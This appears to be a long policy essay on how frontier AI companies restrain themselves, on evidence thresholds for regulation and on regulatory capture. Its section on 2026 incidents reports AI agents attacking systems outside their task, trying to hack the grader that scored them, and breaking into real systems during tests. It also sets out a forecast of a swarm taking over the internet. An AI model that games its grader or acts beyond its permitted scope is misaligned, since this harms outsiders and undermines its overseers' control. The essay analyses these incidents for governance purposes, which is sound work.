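The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Its four layers also set no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back, so in that respect it commits companies to less than the Seoul pledge did. Its advantage is that it gives people inside and outside each company the job of noticing problems.

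The administration announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start" and that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

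On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Duball's summary of the company emails behind the story, executives had wanted faster testing, and it went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI had scored highest on the White House pledges a year earlier, so a good record of disclosure evidently didn't guarantee that managers would slow down when their staff asked them to.

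### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic offers the best recent evidence that companies can hold back without legal force. At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

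Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests, and paused general release of new ones until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei says the delay will continue if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

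The AI Futures Project put the delay into its forecasting model. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Smaller-scale research continues during the six weeks, so the January run can begin with better methods. Amodei concedes that this research will recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Amodei may be right about when that model will be ready, but Lifland is estimating when AI becomes dangerous, which depends on much more than one training run.

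The delay also looks small compared with the recent acceleration. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At twice the speed, a year's worth of progress takes six months, so a six-week delay offsets less than a quarter of the time saved.

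Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses new models for capabilities research should have more effect if the company keeps to it. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, about a tenth of a year. Amodei had hoped in September to gain a year or two. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the plan to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

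However, days of delay are an incomplete measure of caution. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, or has 100 engineers spend a year on monitoring, the model will be safer even if it arrives at nearly the same time. Lifland's estimate counts against the delay as a way of slowing the industry, but it is little help in judging whether the delay makes Anthropic's own models safer.

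Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a short post on LessWrong, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception.

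### Limits that OpenAI proposed

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits on capability and promise not to cross each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on 30 November, saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported.

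Pachocki's main metric is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a fall in perplexity from 8 to 4 cuts the loss from 3 bits to 2. Developers already track perplexity closely, and it improves with better methods as well as with more computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers it much better than a limit on computing power for that reason.

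Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Loss is also easy to game. And a cap on it would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the cap doesn't cover.

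Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity has risen 52% as fast as capability at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure the same is true of the leading companies' models, but if it is, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, since a company that could no longer improve pretraining would work harder on everything else.

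The proposal has already led to some openness. To support it, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which Pachocki admitted would show competitors where the company stood. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures less than two weeks later. But each company would adopt the limits on its own, and a company that crossed one would face only embarrassment. Both companies had earlier weakened promises of this kind when they worried about rivals.

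### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can trust one another's promises only if someone checks them. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for a law. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff were starting to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and desks. METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic can't veto, though it can require METR to remove sensitive information.

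In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

METR's first reports under the Anthropic arrangement show how much depends on these terms. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the argument. Anthropic said it removed the evidence because the details could speed up other developers. That is a sensible safety concern, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason.

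METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that Anthropic controlled would probably not have written that. But METR cannot make the company act on the finding.

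Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

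Without the investigation's findings, nobody outside OpenAI can say which account is right. Both may be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator ought to know. Under a voluntary arrangement, the employer decides what staff may tell evaluators. California's law protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, though a legislature could add them.

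### Bank examiners and the penalties behind them

Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, disputes Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that supervisors are in the banks only because the government requires it, and that banks listen to them because they may face large fines if they don't. He says the monitoring stops working without that requirement and the threat of fines.

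Karpf thinks money would do much to undermine the evaluators' independence. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic staff beside them earn, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, the money will have to come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. He expects the evaluators to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also cites another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

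Anthropic's conditions address part of this. The company wants evaluators who hold no shares in it and don't depend on it financially. But an evaluator could still hope for a job there, and Anthropic could change the conditions or end the arrangement. Gyges's point about authority is therefore the hardest to answer without a statute.

But Enron is a poor example for Karpf's larger claim, because its auditor failed even though American law required listed companies to have their accounts audited and fraud carried heavy penalties. Legal force can stop companies from removing evaluators and attach consequences to their findings, but it can't by itself make evaluators independent. Karpf also disagrees with Amodei less than he suggests, since Amodei called on governments to require the same of other companies when he made his pledge in September.

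### Conviction, business or the prospect of law

Companies have held back to some extent, and whether they continue depends partly on why they did so. Restraint based on conviction might survive a change of government, but restraint meant to head off legislation would probably weaken once legislation looked unlikely.

Amodei is open about the commercial element of what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and uses it to attract staff. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it after a few such messages. He sees similar effects through customers and the press. This probably works well for practices that recruits can see and that require little sacrifice, such as publishing safety research, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to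 give up months of progress. Amodei also says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that this sometimes happens but says that at other times Anthropic doesn't do the right thing.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the November delay was announced. They may have risen for other reasons, and investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter. Whatever the reason, the announcement is weak evidence that Anthropic will accept a large commercial loss. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

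The effect of possible future laws is harder to isolate. The companies already faced the state and European laws, and by promising to hire auditors in 2026 they moved ahead of Illinois's audit requirement. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, recalls that in June the federal government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. In a September poll cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. A company that wanted to avoid stricter rules therefore had good reason to look careful. But Congress was deadlocked and the president opposed new legislation, so fear of a federal statute can hardly explain all of their caution.

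The best evidence that companies hold back out of conviction comes from cases where caution hurt their business and the government either opposed it or took no interest. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms is one such case, but the dispute was over how customers could use a model, and Anthropic did not slow its research.

Sincere concern about AI's dangers can also lead a company to keep going. Another LessWrong reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrated this with rough numbers. In the example, Anthropic's leaders think that AI has an 80% chance of going well if they build it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. By their estimate, stopping while the rival carries on would double the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%, so they will continue, however sincerely they fear a 20% risk. The rival's leaders may believe the same about themselves, and then neither company stops.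 Being more sincere wouldn't make either company stop unless one came to trust the other or something stopped both.

An earlier episode comes closer to testing whether companies hold back without legal force. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, long before any of today's laws, and held it back partly for fear of starting a race. The decision was costly, and nobody had threatened the company with a penalty. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

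## How much evidence of danger should be required before governments act

When Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, its leaders were acting on a suspicion about where AI was heading. A company can do that with its own product, but a government that binds every developer has to justify the burden to people who don't share the suspicion. It therefore has to decide how strong the evidence of danger must be before it imposes binding rules. If it acts on weak evidence, it may write rules against dangers that never appear and overlook the ones that do, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may not get it until a catastrophe happens.

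### The dilemma of early and late control

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that now bears his name. While a technology is young enough to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Control becomes harder partly because people come to depend on the technology. If hospitals and thousands of software companies rely on one AI model, a regulator who withdraws it to fix a fault also interrupts their work.

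Genus and Stirling complain that many people cite Collingridge's dilemma without reading further. Collingridge also proposed ways around it that didn't depend on better forecasts. He advised decision-makers to keep alternatives open and to prefer choices that they could correct quickly and cheaply. He was wary of technologies that combine long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle. Frontier AI, with its huge datacentres, fits much of that description. His advice also applies to the rules themselves, since a law is less risky if legislators can easily undo it.

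*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park and had more than 100 expert contributors, describes a related "evidence dilemma" but makes no policy recommendations. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge's dilemma would arise even if a technology developed slowly and in public, whereas AI companies have the most capable models before anyone outside can study them and keep much of the evidence to themselves.

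Neither dilemma favours acting or waiting in general. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm could be severe, but it sets some risks aside until more evidence arrives. The researchers expect to see those risks coming, as long as safety research speeds up too. Their approach therefore depends on getting a warning, and a simple calculation can show how likely that warning has to be for waiting to be worthwhile.

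### Acting now or waiting for a warning

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, in which case it will do 1,000 units of harm. A rule would cost 10 units and avert half the harm. If the danger is real, there is some probability, w, of a usable warning, meaning one early enough for the government to adopt the same rule in time.

A government that acts now pays 10 for certain and still faces a 5% chance of losing 500, so its expected cost is 10 + 25 = 35. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger isn't real. If the danger is real, it pays 10 for the rule and loses 500 if a warning comes, or loses 1,000 if no warning comes. If w is the probability of a warning when the danger is real, the expected cost of waiting is 0.05 × [510w + 1,000(1 − w)] = 50 − 24.5w.

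| Chance of a usable warning (w) | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 35 | Act now |
| 0.5 | 37.75 | 35 | Act now |
| 0.61 | About 35 | 35 | Equal |
| 0.8 | 30.4 | 35 | Wait |
| 1 | 25.5 | 35 | Wait |

Waiting can be better because the government then imposes the rule only if it turns out to be needed. How likely a usable warning must be depends on how likely the danger is. If the chance of danger is 2%, the rule averts 10 units of harm on average and costs 10, so the government loses nothing by waiting, even if it expects no warning. If the chance of danger is 10%, waiting is better only if the chance of a usable warning is above 82%.

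*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the response to a warning into four steps: detect, understand, decide and intervene. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed 66% of the time, and waiting is slightly better than acting now. At 85%, all four succeed only 52% of the time, and acting now is better. Some safeguards can skip a step. For example, an automatic shutdown can respond to a warning sign before anyone understands its cause.

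The calculation leaves out false alarms, which could lead a government that waits to adopt an unnecessary rule. If this happens in 20% of the cases where the danger isn't real, it adds 1.9 to the expected loss from waiting, which rarely changes the answer. Slow lawmaking matters more. If a warning would come 80% of the time, but the legislature would act in time on only three-quarters of those warnings, then w is 0.6, the expected loss from waiting is 35.3, and the expected loss from acting now is slightly lower.

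The calculation also assumes that an early rule costs the full 10 even if the danger proves imaginary. If the government could discover the mistake and repeal the rule soon enough to save half the cost, acting now would cost 30.25, and waiting would have the lower cost only if w were above 0.81. Frazier proposes expiry dates as a restraint on legislators, but on these numbers they also make early action easier to justify. But repeal is often difficult. Governments tend to keep some of the powers and spending they take on in a crisis, a pattern economists call the ratchet effect.

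The results depend even more on how well the government targets the rule. Suppose a rule written now, with poor evidence, would avert only a quarter of the harm, while one written after a warning would avert half. Acting now then leads to a loss of 47.5, and waiting leads to a smaller loss whenever w is above 0.10. The government could reduce the disadvantage of acting early by replacing the rule once it knew more, but only if it could amend its laws quickly.

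### The case for evidence-based policy

The best reason for what supporters call evidence-based AI policy is that regulation could otherwise target the wrong things. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these and similar statements to criticise them, but warns against treating the people who made them as a single group.

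Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep existing law until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If a model only repeats what people can find with a search engine, restricting it prevents very little harm. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers were more open to regulation. They wanted strong evidence of a risk before governments adopted "highly committal" policies, but supported a registry, incident reporting and monitoring in the meantime.

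In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. If they are right, the 5% in the calculation is just a guess. But a government that refuses to guess must still decide whether to act or wait. With an even chance of a usable warning, waiting is better only if the danger is less than about 4% likely, so a government that waits is acting as though it believed the probability was below that level.

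The absence of past disasters is also weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986. A spacecraft with a 10% chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine flights in a row 39% of the time. Like Dickinson's case-by-case approach, a high evidence threshold works much better for harms that are frequent and small.

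### How a demand for evidence can cause delay

Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but they object to setting the threshold so high that it blocks the rules that would produce more of it. They also think the evidence available today understates the dangers, because companies choose what to publish. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

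Researchers outside the companies are often not fully independent either. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that most academic computer scientists have worked for large technology companies or received money from them. They also note that five of the seventeen people who signed Bommasani's article had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and that the article didn't disclose those ties. The ties don't refute the article's argument, but readers should have been told about them.

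The argument from history is more serious. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades stressing uncertainty and calling for more research, which helped them delay regulation. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and later broke with the company, wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues compare a statement from the 2024 letter to Newsom with one from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965 and one from an opponent of climate action in 1990, and the three are hard to tell apart without the names.

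However, a call for more evidence can be reasonable in one dispute and evasive in another. By 1965, the US surgeon general had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so tobacco's defenders were resisting existing evidence. In 2024, Lofgren could fairly say that nobody had seen an AI model cause mass casualties. Tobacco companies also hid the dangers of their product, whereas Amodei has written at length about the dangers of his. The tobacco history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a call for more evidence, but it doesn't show how much evidence is enough.

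Casper and colleagues also describe how scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it. The prediction gave people a reason to look for the damage. If governments had ignored the prediction because no one had measured any damage, the measurements might have come later.

### How disclosure laws could supply the evidence

To get past the dilemma, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Knowing little about an ingredient may be a good reason for legislators to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require information straight away, since this costs less and helps them decide about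 the ban.

They list fifteen measures of this kind, including model registration, risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, incident reports, and whistleblower protection. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute that studied AI safety. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted several of the others.

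Without a legal duty to assess and record risks, a company may prefer not to know about them. Lawyers advise engineers to be careful about putting hazards in writing, because an injured customer's lawyer could later show the document to a jury. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, decided on appeal in 1981, Ford lost after discussing a risk internally. If every developer has to assess and record its risks, a company can no longer protect itself by avoiding the subject. Courts can compare one company's precautions with another's, and legislators can see which dangers keep recurring before they write stricter rules.

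In the earlier example, suppose a disclosure law costs 1 unit and raises the chance of a usable warning from 0.5 to 0.8. The cost of waiting, including the law, then falls from 37.75 to 31.4, which is less than the 35 it would cost to impose the stricter rule now. A disclosure law can therefore be worthwhile even to someone who thinks the danger is probably imaginary.

California took roughly this route. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report recommends a "trust but verify" approach and draws on historical analysis, modelling and simulations as well as empirical research, so its idea of evidence is broader than harms already observed. Newsom signed SB 53 a few months later.

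Critics worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is how democracies are supposed to work. They are less convincing when they say that most of their fifteen measures would be a light burden. Filling in a registration form takes little time, but giving an outside team access to a new model for a proper risk assessment could take weeks.

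A bigger problem is that the laws may not give legislatures the information they need. Bengio and colleagues judged in February that it was too early to say what effect the laws would have. The state laws may not require developers to report the near misses that could warn a legislature in time. In 2026, the incidents from which people learned most about loss of control injured nobody.

### Claude Mythos Preview

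Amodei's opinions changed a lot during 2026. In a January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he criticised people who had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them", a passage Frazier quotes with approval. Amodei thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be needed, but that it should wait for stronger evidence of imminent danger. In June he wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and called for binding tests. By September he wanted to slow the whole industry down.

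Amodei's main evidence in June was Claude Mythos Preview, which he wrote had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved beyond doubt that AI models had become tools of strategic importance. In February, Bengio and colleagues had already described a growing number of real cyberattacks in which criminals and groups linked to governments used AI. Their account relied largely on security analyses by AI companies.

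Mythos Preview is strong evidence that a dangerous ability exists, which is more than SB 1047's supporters could show in 2024. It doesn't show how much harm the ability will do, which depends on who gets access to such models and whether software companies can use them to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. The evidence also comes from the head of the company that sells the model.

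Mythos Preview is also relevant mainly to one of Amodei's four dangers. He was more tentative about the others, writing that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those tests did not show that a novice could succeed.

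Amodei asked for binding rules on four dangers when he had clear evidence of one. That is a reasonable basis for mandatory tests, because testing is partly a way to find out whether the other dangers are real, but it would be a much weaker basis for a ban.

The evidence that changed Amodei's mind came from his own company's model, not from the disclosure laws he had supported. California's law had been in force for only about five months, and the laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect. His change of view is therefore weak evidence about whether disclosure works, though it shows that a developer can have decisive evidence before a regulator does.

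### Models that attacked real systems

Evidence about loss of control began to accumulate in the summer of 2026. In the incident at OpenAI that helped prompt Amodei's September essay, a swarm of AI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task without being asked to. According to Amodei, some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored its work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

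Anthropic disclosed four less serious incidents between July and September, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

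By September, models from several leading companies had harmed outsiders, or at least trespassed on their systems, while the developers believed they had the tests under control. These incidents answer an objection that was still reasonable in February, when Bengio and colleagues cautioned that bad behaviour in experiments might not carry over to the real world. A safety plan that relies on isolating a model now has to allow for the isolation failing.

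The incidents are weaker evidence about what the models were trying to do. Anthropic's models had been told to hack something and misjudged whether the target was real. A person who fires a gun on a film set without checking whether it is loaded is dangerous but, unlike a murderer, doesn't intend to kill. OpenAI's agents are more worrying because they chose targets outside their task and worked together against them. Even so, pursuing a high score by forbidden means falls short of wanting to take power from humans.

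The incidents also don't show that a catastrophe is close. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast depends on the agents' abilities improving much faster than their behaviour. Developers now have a strong reason to correct the behaviour, and Barnett and colleagues would expect them to succeed. Amodei's dates fall between March and September 2027, so people will soon be able to judge whether he was too pessimistic.

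The more surprising the incidents would be if the danger weren't real, the more they should change someone's mind. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of the danger in the earlier example at 2%, and thinks an incident like OpenAI's is four times as likely if the danger is real. After the incident, the sceptic should raise the estimate to about 7.5%. With an even chance of another usable warning, the expected loss is then about 48 from acting now and about 57 from waiting, so the incident is enough to change the decision. A reader who thinks clumsy but harmless agents would have behaved the same way has no reason to move from 2%. Much of the disagreement about the 2026 incidents is over how much more likely they were if the danger is real.

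### Choosing the threshold in advance

A government can avoid some of this argument by deciding beforehand what it would do if certain evidence appeared. For example, it could require a developer to add specified safeguards before releasing a model if tests find that the model can help a novice build a biological weapon. Like a conditional pause, such a rule can win support from people who doubt that the danger will ever appear. Without an agreed threshold, people who want to delay action can dismiss each new incident as not quite serious enough.

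The evidence that should trigger government action is hard to describe. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of work on the global governance of AI, notes that bans and red lines have historically been more effective than other approaches, but require someone to specify the harm they are meant to prevent. This is easier for a narrow use. For example, the review mentions growing support for keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, where it is fairly clear what the rule forbids.

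Bengio and colleagues compare the different approaches companies have taken in their safety frameworks. OpenAI would halt development of a model that could create "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm" until its safeguards were good enough. xAI sets thresholds using scores on public tests of dangerous abilities. A score is easy to check, but a model may do badly on the test and still be dangerous, or do well without being dangerous. OpenAI's wording covers more cases, but somebody has to decide what counts as unprecedented.

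A list of dangers written in advance can also omit the one that appears first. According to the same comparison, OpenAI's framework covered biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but had no separate category for loss of control, the danger OpenAI's agents illustrated a few months later. The cybersecurity threshold might still have applied to a model like the one those agents used, but only if the model was good enough at hacking, regardless of how badly it behaved.

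A threshold needs to be more accurate when crossing it has more serious consequences. Training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, but Casper and colleagues defend using it for process regulation, where the worst result of a mistake is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. They would want the costs and benefits compared carefully before a government used it to forbid a model. The thresholds in the state laws are therefore easier to defend than those in MIRI's draft treaty, which would prohibit large training runs.

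### Who decides that a line has been crossed

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes combining fixed thresholds with judgement, based on the rules that governments set for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Just as banks with riskier loans have to hold more capital, AI developers would need stronger safeguards for riskier models, including those they use only internally. The requirements would rise gradually, so a company would gain little by keeping a model just below a threshold. But if a model crossed a danger level that officials had declared beforehand, the controls would tighten at once.

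One of Mehta's measures multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two numbers between 0 and 1. The first reflects how autonomously the model can act, and the second how many people and systems it can affect, each compared with the highest level in the industry. A model with a computing figure of 100, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.1 scores 8. If its developer connects the same model to five times as many systems, it scores 40.

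A perfectly isolated model would score zero even if its isolation might fail, so Mehta sets a minimum value for the reach of highly capable models. The summer's incidents support this choice, because several developers wrongly thought their models could not reach real targets. But Mehta's numbers depend on people's estimates, and a precise score could make a rough judgement look more reliable than it is.

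Today the developer usually judges whether the evidence of danger is strong enough to act on. An outside evaluator can disagree, as METR did with Anthropic, but can't act on its view. A government agency could decide instead, though it might be reluctant to challenge a powerful company or too eager to punish an unpopular one.

Mehta's answer, also borrowed from banking, is "guided discretion". Officials would publish a standard measure of how fast capabilities were rising and would have to respond to it in public. They would keep the final say, but would have to give reasons for ignoring a rapid rise. Mehta also wants separate working groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each would prepare its response in advance, because finding a danger doesn't guarantee anyone will deal with it. The scheme would start as a voluntary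 pilot, since no American agency has the authority to demand these reports.

Any such scheme relies on experts, who can set a threshold in the wrong place. Genus and Stirling cite Robert Kehoe, the foremost authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s. The lead industry had funded his laboratory, and his findings became the basis for a mistaken limit on safe exposure.

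## Whether the companies would capture their regulator

Kehoe's limit on lead exposure is an example of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves a special interest, usually the regulated industry, instead of the public. AI companies are well placed to capture their regulator, since they know more about their models than any official does and have begun to spend heavily on elections. If they succeeded, binding law would lose much of its advantage over voluntary promises.

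### Strict rules and weak rules

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic account of regulatory capture. In a passage that Dickinson quotes, Stigler concluded that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A state can do things for companies that they can't do themselves, such as barring newcomers from a market. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new major carrier start since its creation in 1938.

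Voters tolerate such rules because the benefits are concentrated and the costs are spread thinly. For example, a rule might earn five companies $100 million each per year and cost 130 million households $10 each. The public would lose $1.3 billion and the companies would gain $500 million. Yet each company could profitably spend millions defending the rule, while hardly any household would spend an afternoon opposing it to save $10.

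Ernesto Dal Bó's review *Regulatory Capture* (2006) distinguishes a narrow sense of the term from a broad one. In the narrow sense, regulated monopolies manipulate the agency meant to control them. The broad sense covers any influence of special interests over what the state does. The broad sense suits AI better, because companies can get what they want from a legislature before any agency exists, and they may want the opposite of what Stigler's airlines wanted.

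| | Strict rules that keep rivals out | Weak rules that spare the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Laws to expect | Licences; expensive duties for every developer; limits on models that anyone can download | High thresholds; standards that companies write themselves; small fines; a federal law that overrides stricter state laws |
| Likely supporters | Leading companies, against newcomers | Most of the industry |
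| Remedies | Exemptions for small developers; cheap compliance; review by competition authorities | Minimum standards in the statute; expert staff; independent funding; larger penalties |

A remedy for one form of capture can make the other worse. High thresholds protect start-ups from costs they can't afford, but raising a threshold is also an easy way to weaken a law.

The Californian, New York and Illinois laws have most of the features in the right-hand column. That doesn't prove capture, since legislators had other reasons to pass mild laws, including doubts about the evidence. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) uses the term "capture" only when a policy harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence. People disagree about what the public interest requires of AI, so even the first condition is hard to establish.

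### How influence reaches officials

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Most of the experts were American, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
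|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Some of the experts worried that Anthropic's published safety policy and the companies' pledges to the Biden White House were setting the agenda for regulation, and they turned out to be right. All three state laws are based on safety frameworks, which the companies had invented for themselves. Legislators could therefore be confident that developers were able to comply, but the laws started from what the companies were already willing to do.

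Wei and colleagues cite findings that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and that senior European Commission officials held 77% of their registered meetings on AI that year with industry. Lobbying spending has risen since. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Older companies still spend more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone.

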